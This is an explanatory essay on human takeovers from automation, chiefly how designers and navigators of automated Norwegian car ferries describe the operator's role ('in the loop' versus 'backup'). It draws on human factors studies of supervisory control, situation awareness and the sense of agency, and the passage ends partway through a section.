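# "In the loop" or "backup": how designers and operators understand the human role when automation hands back control

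## What it means to take control back from automation

A takeover is a change from automatic to human control of a machine. Takeovers happen in aircraft, cars, power stations and ships, wherever automation can do most of a job and a person has to do the rest. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have examined them since at least the 1970s. They worry that the person has to act well, sometimes quickly, after a stretch with very little to do.

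*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) describes work on the bridge of a Norwegian car ferry, given the pseudonym *Korsvika*. The ferry is 140 metres long, has room for almost 600 passengers and 200 cars, and crosses between two busy ports in under 45 minutes. Shortly after leaving the dock, the navigator presses a button marked AUTO CROSS, and the handles that control the thrusters begin to move by themselves. The captain sits back and looks out of the window, glancing occasionally at the radar and the electronic chart.

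At the time of the study, the automatic system could follow the route and adjust the speed, but it could not avoid collisions. Navigators still had to do that, and small pleasure boats gave them the most trouble. The people aboard often don't know the rules of navigation and tend to underestimate the ferry's speed. The ferry loses little time when it has to give way. The navigator presses MANUAL, reduces thrust, lets the other vessel cross ahead, and then presses AUTO CROSS again.

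The takeover happened because someone was looking out of the window and understood what the boat was about to do. No alarm had sounded and nothing had broken down.

### Supervising and steering

Before pressing MANUAL, the navigator was doing what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the continuous controlling and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. The term rests on an analogy with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains that a manager gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and pushes the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

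Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps, all of which the ferry's navigator performs. The navigator plans the crossing, instructs the computer by pressing AUTO CROSS, monitors the crossing, intervenes if a boat gets in the way, and learns something for the next plan, such as that holidaymakers misjudge the ferry's speed. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat at short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning over much longer ones. The work is intermittent and relies more on judgement than on hand-eye coordination.

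A driver keeping a car in its lane continuously makes small corrections, each of which changes the car's position on the road and the forces the driver feels in the steering wheel. With automatic lane-keeping, the driver can still see the road but may no longer feel those forces, as Lee and Seppelt point out in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. They argue that passive watching differs in kind from the watching people do while they steer, because in manual control perception guides action and action guides perception. A driver who only supervises takes no steering action that would test their understanding of the situation.

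The idea of supervisory control came from a setting where quick takeovers were impossible. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, traces it to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in long-range space flight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the systems on board. On the ferry there is no such delay, and the navigator can take over the thrusters by pressing one button, which makes a rescue by hand possible but also makes it tempting to design a system that relies on one.

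### Where "the loop" comes from

Discussions of takeovers often refer to "the loop", a term with a fairly exact meaning in control engineering. A feedback loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing and correcting.

Suppose the ferry should be heading due east, at 90 degrees on the compass, and a gust pushes the bow round to 87. A sensor measures the heading. The controller subtracts the measured heading from the wanted one and finds an error of 3 degrees. It then adjusts the thrusters to turn the bow back to the right. The sensor measures again, the error is now perhaps 1 degree, and the next correction is smaller. In the simplest kind of controller the correction is proportional to the error:

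*correction = K × (wanted heading − measured heading)*

where K is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. Engineers call this loop closed because the effect of each correction comes back as the next measurement. An open-loop controller would turn the bow by some preset amount and never check the result.

Whoever or whatever connects the measurement to the correction closes the loop. When steering by hand, the navigator closes it by observing, comparing and correcting. During an automatic crossing, sensors and software close it. Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in the strict sense as a person supervising a computer "that itself closes a control loop". They also allow a looser sense, in which the computer only processes data for display or turns a command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees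 and acts through the computer in both cases.

One of the earliest uses of the phrase "out of the loop" is in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which describes situations where the human controller "could be left out of the loop" while a computer directs the planes. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found the patent while trying to define the phrase in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. They also describe experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots whose aircraft had been under automatic control were slower to notice changes in the aircraft's handling, and recovered less well, than pilots who had been flying by hand.

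Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, found early on that they disagreed about what "the loop" was, partly because driving has several. The inner loop is steering and braking, which runs over milliseconds to seconds. The next is manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or responding to a hazard, which take seconds to minutes. The outermost is choosing and following a route, over minutes to hours. The ferry has the same layers. Its automation took over the innermost loop and left the navigator to respond to other boats, so the navigator still had a decision to make every time a sailing boat appeared, even with hands off the controls.

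### In, on and out of the loop

The group settled on the definitions below, which depend on whether the person is physically controlling the vehicle and whether they are monitoring the situation, including what the automation is doing. The ferry has been added as an illustration.

| Physical control? | Monitoring? | Position | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In the loop | The navigator steers by hand past a small boat |
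| No | Yes | On the loop | The ship steers itself and the navigator follows the traffic |
| No | No | Out of the loop | The ship steers itself and the navigator's mind is elsewhere |
| Yes | No | Out of the loop | The navigator has the handles but isn't following events |

The last row can look odd, but anyone who has driven a familiar road while thinking about something else will recognise it.

"Monitoring" requires understanding what is happening and how it is likely to develop, as well as looking at the water. Merat and colleagues take this requirement from the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. An experienced driver on a quiet road can monitor well without concentrating hard. The boundaries between the positions are also gradual. If a car steers itself but the driver can still feel the forces in the wheel, the driver remains partly in the steering loop.

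Under these definitions, a person who only watches is on the loop, not in it. The *Korsvika*'s captain, however alert, is therefore on the loop for most of an automatic crossing. Designers often use "in the loop" more broadly, for an operator who knows what the system is doing and can act on it at once. That is fine as shorthand, but it doesn't distinguish operators who have been steering from those who have only been watching, and the old flying experiments suggest that this difference matters.

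Writers on the oversight of artificial intelligence define the three terms differently. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) say that a human in the loop influences every decision cycle of the system, while a human on the loop supervises and interrupts when needed. When the human is out of the loop, the system carries out its task independently. These definitions describe an arrangement that somebody has chosen, whereas Merat and colleagues describe a person's state at a given moment, which may change while the arrangement stays the same. For example, a shipowner's procedures can place a navigator on the loop, but the navigator may be out of it by mid-afternoon. Both schemes class a person who is monitoring the system as on the loop.

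How much a takeover demands depends partly on how closely the person was following the situation beforehand. A navigator who has not been following the traffic must work out what is going on as well as take control of the ship. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) warns against assuming that people can return to the loop instantly. Merat and colleagues left open whether a driver who is out of the loop can safely return to it without first watching for a while.

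### Who starts a takeover, and why

Researchers use "takeover" and "handover" loosely, sometimes for the same event. *When terminology hinders research*, a review of the vocabulary in automated driving, treats them as parallel processes in every change of control, since one party gives up control while the other assumes it. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* draws more useful distinctions, classifying changes of control by who initiates them, whether they are required, and who is in control afterwards. For changes that leave a person in control, these criteria distinguish three situations that place quite different demands on the operator.

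In a requested takeover, the automation prompts a person to take control. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a design exercise built around such a request. A partly submerged log blocks the path of an automated ferry, which stops, holds its position and notifies an operator on shore. The operator assesses the situation and can switch to manual control. Holding position is the ferry's fallback state, the safe condition it enters by itself if nobody takes over. Because the ferry is already in that state when the notification arrives, the operator has some time to think, much more than a driver whose car requests a takeover at motorway speed.

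In a self-initiated takeover, the operator steps in without being asked, as the *Korsvika*'s navigator does when a small boat gets in the way. The operator has to notice the need to take over as well as act on it. Even an excellent alarm would not help the navigator, because the system cannot detect the boat.

Some self-initiated takeovers are discretionary, meaning the automation is working as designed and could carry on, but the operator prefers to steer. In windy weather, one navigator on the *Korsvika* takes over and sails a little north and then a little south across the waves, so that the ferry rolls less and passengers are more comfortable. This is partly a matter of safety too, since the same navigator remarked that people can fall and hurt themselves when the ship rolls. But the automatic crossing is not faulty, so a log of malfunctions would not show why the navigator took over.

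Studies of driving have concentrated on takeovers that the car requests, with limited time to respond. This focus makes sense for cars that issue such requests, but it covers little of what the ferry navigators do. A design team that knows only these studies could easily come to think of a takeover as a response to an alarm.

### Levels of automation

Hawley and colleagues report Sheridan's view that few systems are purely manual or purely automatic. His scale has ten levels, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it does everything and ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves, at level 6 it allows the operator a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the operator. The car and shipping industries have shorter scales with the same basic structure.

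One vessel may have different levels of automation for different tasks, so a single number can be misleading. The *Korsvika* was highly automated at keeping to its route but had no automation for avoiding other boats.

The middle levels of automation depend on a person because the machine can do the work, often better than a human would, only under certain conditions. Outside those conditions, someone has to recognise that the machine has reached its limits and take over. As the automation improves, the person takes over less often and gets less practice, which is one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s.

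Newer ferries automate more of the trip but still involve a person. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* describes the MF *Estelle*, a passenger ferry on which an operator on board starts the trip. The ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks automatically, with manual control available if needed. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has planned to go further on the Lavik–Oppedal route, with ferries that sail autonomously while people monitor them from shore. According to Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations*, the ferry company there could face penalties of up to 240 million kroner if it misses its automation targets. Such a contract reflects an assumption about what takeovers are for, which the person at the controls may not share.

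Designers must decide what the operator will see, how much warning there will be, and which situations the operator must handle. These decisions depend on how designers understand the operator's job. Operators form their own understanding of it by doing the work. When Veitch and colleagues interviewed both groups, designers spoke of a person "in the loop" and navigators spoke of being the "backup". Do designers and operators understand the operator's job in a takeover the same way?

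## What designers and navigators said on two automated ferries

Veitch and colleagues concluded that designers and navigators don't understand the human role in the same way. They interviewed nine people who design or study automated ship systems and five who navigate automated ferries, and also made observations on the bridge of the *Korsvika*. Because there were only fourteen interviews and the conclusion rests on a few phrases, it matters how the researchers obtained those phrases and what people were talking about when they used them.

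### How the researchers worked

In autumn 2019, Veitch and colleagues interviewed nine experts on remote operations centres, which are control rooms on land where people supervise or steer ships. The experts came from universities, applied research and industry. The team calls all nine "designers", although some did research. The study became a comparison only after the ninth interview, when the team decided that it also needed to hear from navigators.

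The first author then spent time on the *Korsvika*'s bridge, taking notes and photographs. In summer 2021 the team interviewed three of the ferry's eight deck officers, and then two navigators from a second ferry, the *Vikhammer*. That ferry belonged to another company and had automatic crossing but no automatic docking. All five interviewees were captains or chief mates (captains' deputies) and held Norway's highest deck officer licence. Few people did this work at the time, so the researchers describe the interviewees only broadly. The names of both ferries and all the interviewees are pseudonyms.

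Letting each round of interviews determine whom to approach next is a standard part of grounded theory, a family of methods in which researchers build an explanation from their material instead of testing one they chose beforehand. This approach suits a little-studied subject. But the researchers added questions as they went along, so the two groups may not have answered the same ones.

Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, in person or by video call. One researcher led the conversation while another transcribed it word for word. The navigators spoke in confidence, without colleagues or managers in the room, which probably made it easier to admit to being bored or out of practice. Some interviews were in Norwegian. The researchers translated these into English but don't give the original wording, which is unfortunate because the study's main finding is that two groups use different words.

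The team wrote 101 memos, dated notes that ranged from around a line to long descriptions. The first author and two graduate students marked several hundred passages in the material that seemed relevant and sorted these "codes" into broader categories. They tried to use the interviewees' own words as labels. "Backup" became one of the main categories, although only two of the five navigators used the word. The researchers also included related remarks, such as navigator Ola's description of becoming an operator who watches the systems and is "ready to press a button if there's a bug". The researchers developed the categories over several rounds of discussion but report no measure of how often the coders agreed.

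### One crossing on the *Korsvika*

The captain and the chief mate take turns at the controls during a working day of ten and a half hours. Once the vehicles are aboard, the navigator radios "Lift up!" to the bosuns, who do the physical work on the main deck, and they close and secure the ramp. The navigator can then leave the dock "at the handles", the crew's expression for steering by hand, or press a button and let the automatic docking system do it. Veitch and colleagues report that the crew used automatic docking on 50 to 70 percent of voyages. They give the same range elsewhere for crossings in automatic mode, so it may be a rough figure for the automation as a whole.

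Once the ferry is clear of the dock, the navigator reports the departure to the vessel traffic service, an onshore centre that tracks shipping in the area, and hears back about any relevant traffic. The service typically doesn't detect small leisure boats, and neither does the ferry's automation, so a navigator who has just pressed AUTO CROSS still has to watch for them. Cameras in the bow recorded passing traffic, and developers could use the recordings to train collision-avoidance software for later versions.

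The shipowner requires two people on the bridge at all times. While one navigator rests or does other work, a bosun acts as lookout from the chair beside the captain. Larger ships cause little trouble, because their crews know the rules, and the navigators usually agree by radio which ship will pass behind the other. If the ferry has to give way, the navigator takes over until the other ship has passed.

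Near the far side, a loud beep sounds and a recorded voice announces that docking is about to start. The captain presses AUTO DOCK, and the ferry moves slowly towards the quay. If the captain ignores the alert, the ferry stops some distance from the quay and holds its position, which is its fallback state. The mate returns to the bridge for the docking, and the bosun goes below to prepare for unloading. The captain announces, "Betty's taking care of it," and the mate acknowledges.

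Two of the five navigators, both from the *Korsvika*, called the automation Betty, after its recorded woman's voice. They talked about Betty much as they might talk about a colleague. It was "ingenious" in fog, because it could dock with no visibility, but it could also be a "nag" and "do weird things". Ola added that Betty has no thoughts of its own. The nickname also had a practical use. Robin, another of the *Korsvika*'s navigators, explained that when only the ordinary autopilot is on, they say "Betty's not taking care of it". Two officers who share a bridge have to agree on what is steering the ship, and the phrase lets them do so quickly.

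After the ferry has unloaded and loaded again, the officers slide their chairs forward, turn them 180 degrees and sail back.

Nobody has to steer the *Korsvika* on a normal crossing, since the prompt before docking requires only a button press. The *Vikhammer* had no automatic docking, so somebody presumably had to bring it in by hand at the end of each trip.

### What the navigators said about their role

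The study's label for the job, "backup", came from Robin, who said, "We are the backup if something happens." Henrik, also from the *Korsvika*, described the same change: "You go from being the one who performs something to just monitoring something." He added that things get interesting when the screen no longer shows the right picture. Ola said the job hasn't changed, "but in auto you can sit back and let the system do it".

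Ola and Henrik seem to disagree about whether the job is a new one. Veitch and colleagues reconcile their views by separating responsibility from control. On this reading, a captain who serves as the backup is still fully responsible for the safety of everyone aboard but no longer controls the ship for most of the trip.

The navigators described two situations in which they take over. The need is clear when they must avoid a collision, because the automation can't do it and the international collision regulations require action in good time. Rough weather is less clear. Robin steers across the waves to reduce rolling, following a rule of thumb that the navigators share: "if it's blowing, we steer manually". Veitch, the interviewer, asked again to make sure he had understood that the reason was passengers' comfort.

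Manual steering practice differed sharply between the ferries. The *Korsvika*'s crew made a point of steering by hand during each shift, while Magnus on the *Vikhammer* had not sailed a crossing manually for a year and a half. This difference matters for interpreting the navigators' comments, because nearly all the quotations about being a backup come from Robin, Henrik and Ola, who all appear to have worked on the *Korsvika*. Magnus's published remarks concern how seldom he steers. The *Vikhammer*'s navigators may well have seen themselves as backups too, but the quotations provide much less evidence about them.

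### What the designers said

When the interviewers asked about the future of autonomous ships, the designers mostly described a central control room that didn't exist yet, where trained operators would watch over fleets with small crews or none. Vidar summed up the undertaking as "moving work farther from the pointy end to more distributed locations". The "pointy end" is work in the field, with its physical dangers. The designers told Veitch and colleagues that this move would improve logistics and let companies manage staff and ships centrally.

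All nine imagined screens full of data. Five compared the future operator to the staff of a vessel traffic service. Traffic service staff can only influence a ship by talking to its crew, whereas an operator in a remote operations centre could take control of it. The researchers describe the resulting job as a combination of remote captain and traffic director.

The designers disagreed about the control room. Some wanted it to accommodate work as it happens on a ship's bridge, while others thought it needed a fresh design with its own requirements. Nobody knew how many ships one person could look after. That number depends on how automated the ships are, and the designers cited at least three different scales of automation. They also lacked the detailed rules that govern conventional ships, so they would have to convince regulators that a design met its safety goals. One designer, Tommy,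 wanted operators' response time measured to help with such approvals.

In this setting, four of the nine talked about an operator being "in the loop". Alexander, the only one of the four quoted on this, thought the key challenge would be to get the operator "in the loop of what is going on" as quickly as possible.

### The two discrepancies

Veitch and colleagues identify two differences between the designers and the navigators. One is in how they understand a person's decision to take over. The designers favoured models in which the person takes in and processes information in stages, and four of the nine brought up situation awareness without prompting. Karl, for example, said a control room needs three things: data to monitor and control the ships, a display that makes the data understandable, and a projection into the future. These correspond to perceiving, understanding and projecting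 in Endsley's model. The navigators never mentioned situation awareness or its stages. They relied on experience and rules of thumb. The researchers' main example is Robin, who decided to steer by hand just by imagining how the crossing would feel to the passengers.

The navigators talked differently from the designers, but it is harder to tell whether they also decided differently. Robin notices the wind, understands that the ferry will roll, and expects that people may fall. A designer could easily fit this into Karl's three boxes as perceiving, understanding and projecting. Endsley's model is a researcher's description of what competent people do, and a captain doesn't need its vocabulary to do those things. But Karl's list covers data about the ships and leaves out the reason for acting, which for Robin was concern for people on the passenger deck.

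The other difference is in how people reconcile responsibility with handing tasks and decisions to a machine. Navigators remained responsible and felt the loss of direct control. Designers, according to the researchers, treated the navigator as a component in a larger system who watches the automatic loop and must close it immediately when it breaks.

Much of this reading comes from the phrase's origins in control engineering. In the remark, Alexander talks about speed and understanding and doesn't mention who is responsible for the ship.

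The counts behind both differences are small, and some are missing.

| | Designers (9) | Navigators (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Used "in the loop" | 4 | No count given |
| Referred to situation awareness | 4 | 0 |
| Said "backup" outright | No count given | 2 |

Suppose that four of the fourteen interviewees were going to mention situation awareness, and that chance alone determined which four. The probability that all of them would be designers is

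*C(9,4) / C(14,4) = 126 / 1001 ≈ 0.13*

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. A split this clean would turn up by luck about one time in eight. Grounded theory doesn't depend on such sums, and a single remark can be revealing however few people make it. But the counts can't support a general claim about how designers and navigators talk.

### The companion paper

*From captain to button-presser* (Veitch, Christensen and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same year, gives a more negative account of the navigators' new role. The researchers interviewed five operators on ferries that had recently received automated navigation systems, and analysed the text using quantitative methods and grounded theory. The operators described a shift towards a backup role, in which they press a button to start the automation and step in to stop it when things go wrong. The researchers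 link this shift to boredom, deskilling, stretched resources and "compromised organizational harmony", all contrary to the aim of making the work safer and more efficient. The interviews can establish that operators experienced these problems, but not how much safety or performance suffered.

The five operators in this second study are probably the same five people interviewed for the first. Both papers appeared in 2022, report five interviews with navigators on newly automated ferries, and share three authors, Veitch, Alsos and Steinert. There were also few such navigators to interview. Unless someone confirms that the two groups differ, it is sensible to treat the papers as two analyses of one set of interviews rather than count the second as independent support for the first.

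In the companion paper, Veitch and colleagues also blur the contrast between the two terms by applying the designers' phrase to the navigators. In the summary, they describe operators as always "in the loop" and ready to take over, and then report that the operators see themselves as backups. The phrase also fits poorly with their findings, since a bored operator may well have stopped following what the ship is doing.

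### How far to trust the finding

The most serious weakness is that the two groups were describing different workplaces. The designers had in mind a future control room, where one person might look after several ships on screens, while the navigators had in mind the bridge they worked on, with windows, a lookout and one ship. One person who had done both jobs might well have described them in different words. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that no full-scale remote operations centre for such ships existed and that they used the ferries as an approximation. They call their results speculative. The ferry study later became part of a doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), which centres on a prototype control room.

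The interviews also took place almost two years apart, and the researchers don't report asking the designers about "backup" or the navigators about "in the loop". Ocean Autonomy reported in April 2026 that the shore-monitored ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal route were due to start that autumn. Researchers may then be able to make a better comparison by asking the people who design and staff such a service about the same takeovers on the same ships.

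*Adopt or adapt?* (Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik, 2023), a study by a separate team with a larger sample, offers some support. The team spent nine days on six automated Norwegian car ferries and interviewed 33 crew members, 19 of them bridge officers. They found that crews used the automation in ways its developers hadn't intended. As a ferry nears the dock, a series of alarms prompts the navigator to take over or start automatic docking. One captain preferred to let the ferry glide in until the third or fourth alarm, because taking over at the first meant accelerating to keep the system out of its manoeuvring mode.

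Crews also used the fallback state deliberately. When they had to queue for a berth, they ignored the alarms until the ferry stopped and held its position. This spared them constant small corrections and left them more attention for the lookout. According to Aalberg and colleagues, no manual or company procedure described this practice. It spread by word of mouth after someone tried it on a calm evening.

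The developers had meant the alarms as prompts and the fallback state as a safeguard, but these crews treated both as tools for running the ferry well. That fits the idea that designers and navigators see takeovers differently. It doesn't confirm the contrast between "in the loop" and "backup", because Aalberg and colleagues interviewed crew members, not designers, and were not studying those words. Some navigators may also have spoken to both teams, because there were so few automated ferries.

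### One state or two jobs?

Veitch and colleagues use the two expressions inconsistently. In their results, they describe "in the loop" as "the state of mind one must be in to take over control" and say that navigators called this state "backup". In their conclusion, both expressions are names for a role. Between these two passages, they write that navigators were "more than just 'in the loop'" and acted as custodians of the automation, overseeing it and judging when its decisions suited the situation. If the navigators were more than in the loop, the two expressions can't mean the same thing.

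A simpler reading of the quotations is that the two terms describe different things. Alexander's "in the loop" is a condition that a person can enter or leave, and he worries about how to get an operator into it quickly. Robin's "backup" is a position that Robin holds for the whole crossing, whether following the traffic and ready to take over or daydreaming. A designer and a navigator could therefore each use their own term without disagreeing.

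"Backup" is also an imperfect description of the navigators' work. In ordinary technical use, a backup is a spare that sits idle until the main system fails. Comments from seafarers published by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, include a request for "backup systems that take over if an error is triggered". Robin does much more than that, including responding when a sailing boat crosses the route or the wind picks up, even though the automation hasn't failed.

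Erik Aleksander Veitch, the first author, later used the navigators' word "backup" for the kind of operator the designers had been imagining. His NTNU staff page lists a 2024 talk called "Being backup is hard work", about experiments in a simulated remote operations centre.

The case for two different jobs rests on what people described doing, and the best example is taking over in wind. Alexander's operator has to catch up with events after something has gone wrong, while Robin has been watching the waves all along and takes over from a system that is working properly. This one case is enough to show that designing only for failures and urgent requests would leave out part of the navigators' work. It doesn't show that the nine designers would have disagreed, since nobody reports having asked them.

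## Why the two accounts differ

There are at least five plausible reasons why designers talked about a person "in the loop" and navigators about being the "backup". The two groups may have different ideas of how people make decisions. Navigators may be describing what it is like to be responsible for a ship they aren't steering. Designers may need a role that a regulator can approve, or they may not know what happens aboard. Or the groups may have had different workplaces in mind, in which case there is less to explain. Several of these could be true at once. Veitch and colleagues emphasise decision-making and responsibility, but their interviews also contain evidence on the others.

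### How people decide to take over

Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. Imagine that a ferry is heading east at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles an hour. A sailing boat one nautical mile ahead and half a nautical mile to the south is heading north at 6 knots. The positions, courses and speeds belong to level 1. Seeing that the two paths cross is level 2. Level 3 is working out what happens if nobody turns:

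*ferry: 1 / 12 of an hour = 5 minutes to the crossing point*

*boat: 0.5 / 6 of an hour = 5 minutes to the crossing point*

A designer can turn each level of situation awareness into a requirement for a display. When a boat is five minutes from a collision, the display should show it, mark it as a danger and predict where and when the paths will meet. This is probably why Karl turned to this model when asked what a control room needs. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that systems under test are commonly required to maintain or improve situation awareness, although testers have no single standard way to measure it.

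By contrast, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions*, published in the 1980s, that a plan cannot determine in advance what people will do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank, but once in the current they rely on skill and on what the water is doing. Veitch and colleagues apply this idea to the ferries. The automation follows a plan, and the navigator can sit back as long as the plan suits the circumstances. When it doesn't, the navigator has to improvise.

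Gary Klein, a psychologist who interviewed fire commanders in the same decade, gave a more detailed account of how experienced people act under pressure. The commanders seldom compared options. A commander recognised a fire as a familiar kind, which brought a workable action to mind. The commander then imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

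Robin's decision to steer by hand in wind looks a lot like what Klein calls a recognition-primed decision. The navigators had a rule of thumb that linked a familiar condition to an action, and Robin imagined how the crossing would feel to passengers. So Klein's account seems closer to the way navigators talk. But Robin's reasoning also fits the three levels in Endsley's account, so the example doesn't show that Endsley's account is wrong about navigators.

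Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, distinguishes being aware of a situation from choosing what to do about it. A designer and a captain who know the same things about the wind could still disagree about whether to take over, and better data on the display would not settle the disagreement, because only one of them counts passengers' comfort as a reason.

The interviews are also weak evidence of how people think. Karl was listing what a control room should provide, whereas Robin was explaining a past action, and people's explanations of their own decisions are often tidier than the decisions were. Not all the designers pictured operators moving through three stages in order. Two distinguished between information an operator deliberately looks for and information that catches the operator's attention unprompted.

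### The dispute over situation awareness

Some researchers think that situation awareness, the designers' favourite concept, explains very little. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) complain that their field too often relies on "folk models", everyday explanations presented as science. Their main example is complacency, people's supposed tendency to trust automation too much, but the criticism extends to situation awareness.

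Dekker and Hollnagel make three objections to folk models. They argue that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. Suppose an investigator blames a navigator's failure to see a sailing boat on a loss of situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is that the navigator didn't see the boat, the investigator has restated the failure without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather researchers study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

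The objection applies at least as well to "in the loop". Alexander wanted to get an operator into the loop quickly, but there are several ways to judge when the operator is in it. The operator might have looked at the right screen, be able to describe the traffic, or have taken hold of the controls, and each of these would give a different time.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) replied to a decade of such criticism and concluded that the critics had misunderstood her model. She answered the charge that it was too static by pointing to its feedback loop, through which people gather information and act on their surroundings. She also compared it with rival theories, including one in which awareness belongs to a whole system of people and instruments. She rejected the idea that a display can be aware of anything, arguing that information on a screen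 counts only once somebody knows it. Wickens largely sided with her, strongly endorsing the concept's usefulness and agreeing that its critics had made the errors she listed.

The charge of circularity is fair when an investigator infers lost awareness from an accident alone, but much weaker when someone measures awareness separately. Endsley's own technique is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. An operator can fail those questions without having an accident, or pass them and crash anyway, so the idea can be tested. It can therefore help a designer choose what to display, but not decide which takeovers are worth making.

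### Responsible but not steering

Someone who steers a ship by hand feels that they are making it turn. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Some researchers measure it by asking people how much control they felt, while others use indirect signs, such as how short the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result seems. Veitch and colleagues interpret "backup" as describing the position of navigators who had lost some of this feeling but were still responsible for the ship.

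Experiments suggest that automation can weaken the sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes an earlier flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, in which participants had to avoid another aircraft. Without automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The experimenters automated the choice of heading, then the setting as well, and finally all three steps, so that participants only watched. The more the computer did, the less strongly participants felt that they had avoided the collision themselves.

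Ueda and colleagues found a less straightforward pattern when people kept their hands on the controls. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that slid unpredictably across a screen. A computer moved the cursor nearer the target than the joystick alone would have put it:

*visible error = (1 − a) × error made with the joystick*

where *a* is the level of automation. If a participant was 30 pixels off target, the cursor would appear about 20 pixels off at 33 percent automation and only 3 pixels off at 90 percent. At 100 percent it followed the target perfectly, whatever the participant did. The researchers didn't tell participants about any of this. Each trial lasted about 17 seconds, after which participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they thought they had done.

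Participants felt more in control with 33 percent automation than with none. At 66 percent, their ratings of control were not reliably different from those without automation, and at 100 percent they were lower. Yet their ratings of their own performance kept rising up to full automation. In the second experiment, which tested levels between 80 and 100 percent, felt control began to decline above 90 percent. Ueda and colleagues conclude that even a small contribution to steering may be enough to preserve a sense of agency.

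That figure doesn't apply to a ferry that crosses automatically on, say, 90 percent of its trips. In the experiment, 90 percent was how far the computer corrected the cursor at every moment while the person kept steering. If participants stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, the cursor disappeared. A navigator who has pressed AUTO CROSS isn't steering at all, and knows it. The last stage of the flight-simulator study, where people only watched, is a closer match.

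Even that match is loose, because Ueda and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 31, weren't responsible for passengers, and gave their ratings after a few seconds' work. A captain may supervise for most of an hour and can take control back at any point, which could preserve a feeling of command that a short laboratory task doesn't allow. The ratings also don't show whether people who feel less control take over later or less skilfully.

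If losing the feel of steering makes people think of themselves as backups, the *Vikhammer*'s navigators, who hardly ever steered, should have talked that way most. But the published interview remarks about being a backup come mostly from the *Korsvika*. The interviews therefore don't support the explanation, but they included only two people from the *Vikhammer*, so they can't refute it either.

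A loss of agency could in any case explain only the navigators' half of the difference. The designers had no steering to lose.

### What designers need the role to be

Designers have to get their systems approved. Because there were no detailed rules for highly automated ships, they expected to have to demonstrate that a design met its safety goals, which requires something they can measure.

This is why Tommy cared so much about response times. Tommy wanted to document that a system gives, for example, ten seconds' warning, and that research shows its operators have the training to cope with that. A team can test this by putting fifty operators in a simulator, sounding an alert and timing their responses. It can't test "the navigator steers by hand when that would be kinder to the passengers" in the same way, because no alert marks when to start timing and two good captains might disagree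 about when steering by hand is kinder.

The designers' other main aim, running ships with smaller crews, also gives them a good reason to define takeovers as rare responses to trouble when their plans depend on one person supervising many ships. Suppose one person on land looks after ten ferries and each needs help 1 percent of the time. The ferries will occupy that person for about a tenth of the day. But if the person also steers by hand whenever it is windy, and the ferries work the same stretch of coast, all ten will need steering on the same afternoon.

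Navigators may also take over when nothing is wrong with the automation. The *Vikhammer*'s Magnus said that the crew might occasionally steer by hand when there was an ambulance call. The automatic crossing was meant to keep energy consumption as low as possible, Magnus explained, but an ambulance is a matter of life and health. Saving energy was sensible on every other trip. People hardly ever steered this ferry, so wanting to take over by choice doesn't depend on being in the habit of doing it.

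This explanation accounts best for the designers' stress on speed, but the evidence for it is still thin. Five of the nine described a transition that involved testing, verification and approval, but only one published quotation, Tommy's, is about timing operators for that purpose. Some of the nine were academics, who presumably had no ship to get approved. If purposes shape the language, the academics should have talked about timing less than the people in industry did, but Veitch and colleagues don't break down the remarks by employer.

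The two accounts can differ in purpose even when the designer knows what operators do. A designer may know that captains take over in wind but leave this out of a safety case, the documents that argue for approval, because captains don't have to take over to keep the ship safe.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Designers may really not know how operators do their work. Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", which is how people assume a job gets done, including their own, from "work as done", which is what happens. Hollnagel and Dekker, who also criticised folk models, argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) that the two will always differ, because working conditions keep changing and nobody can imagine them all.

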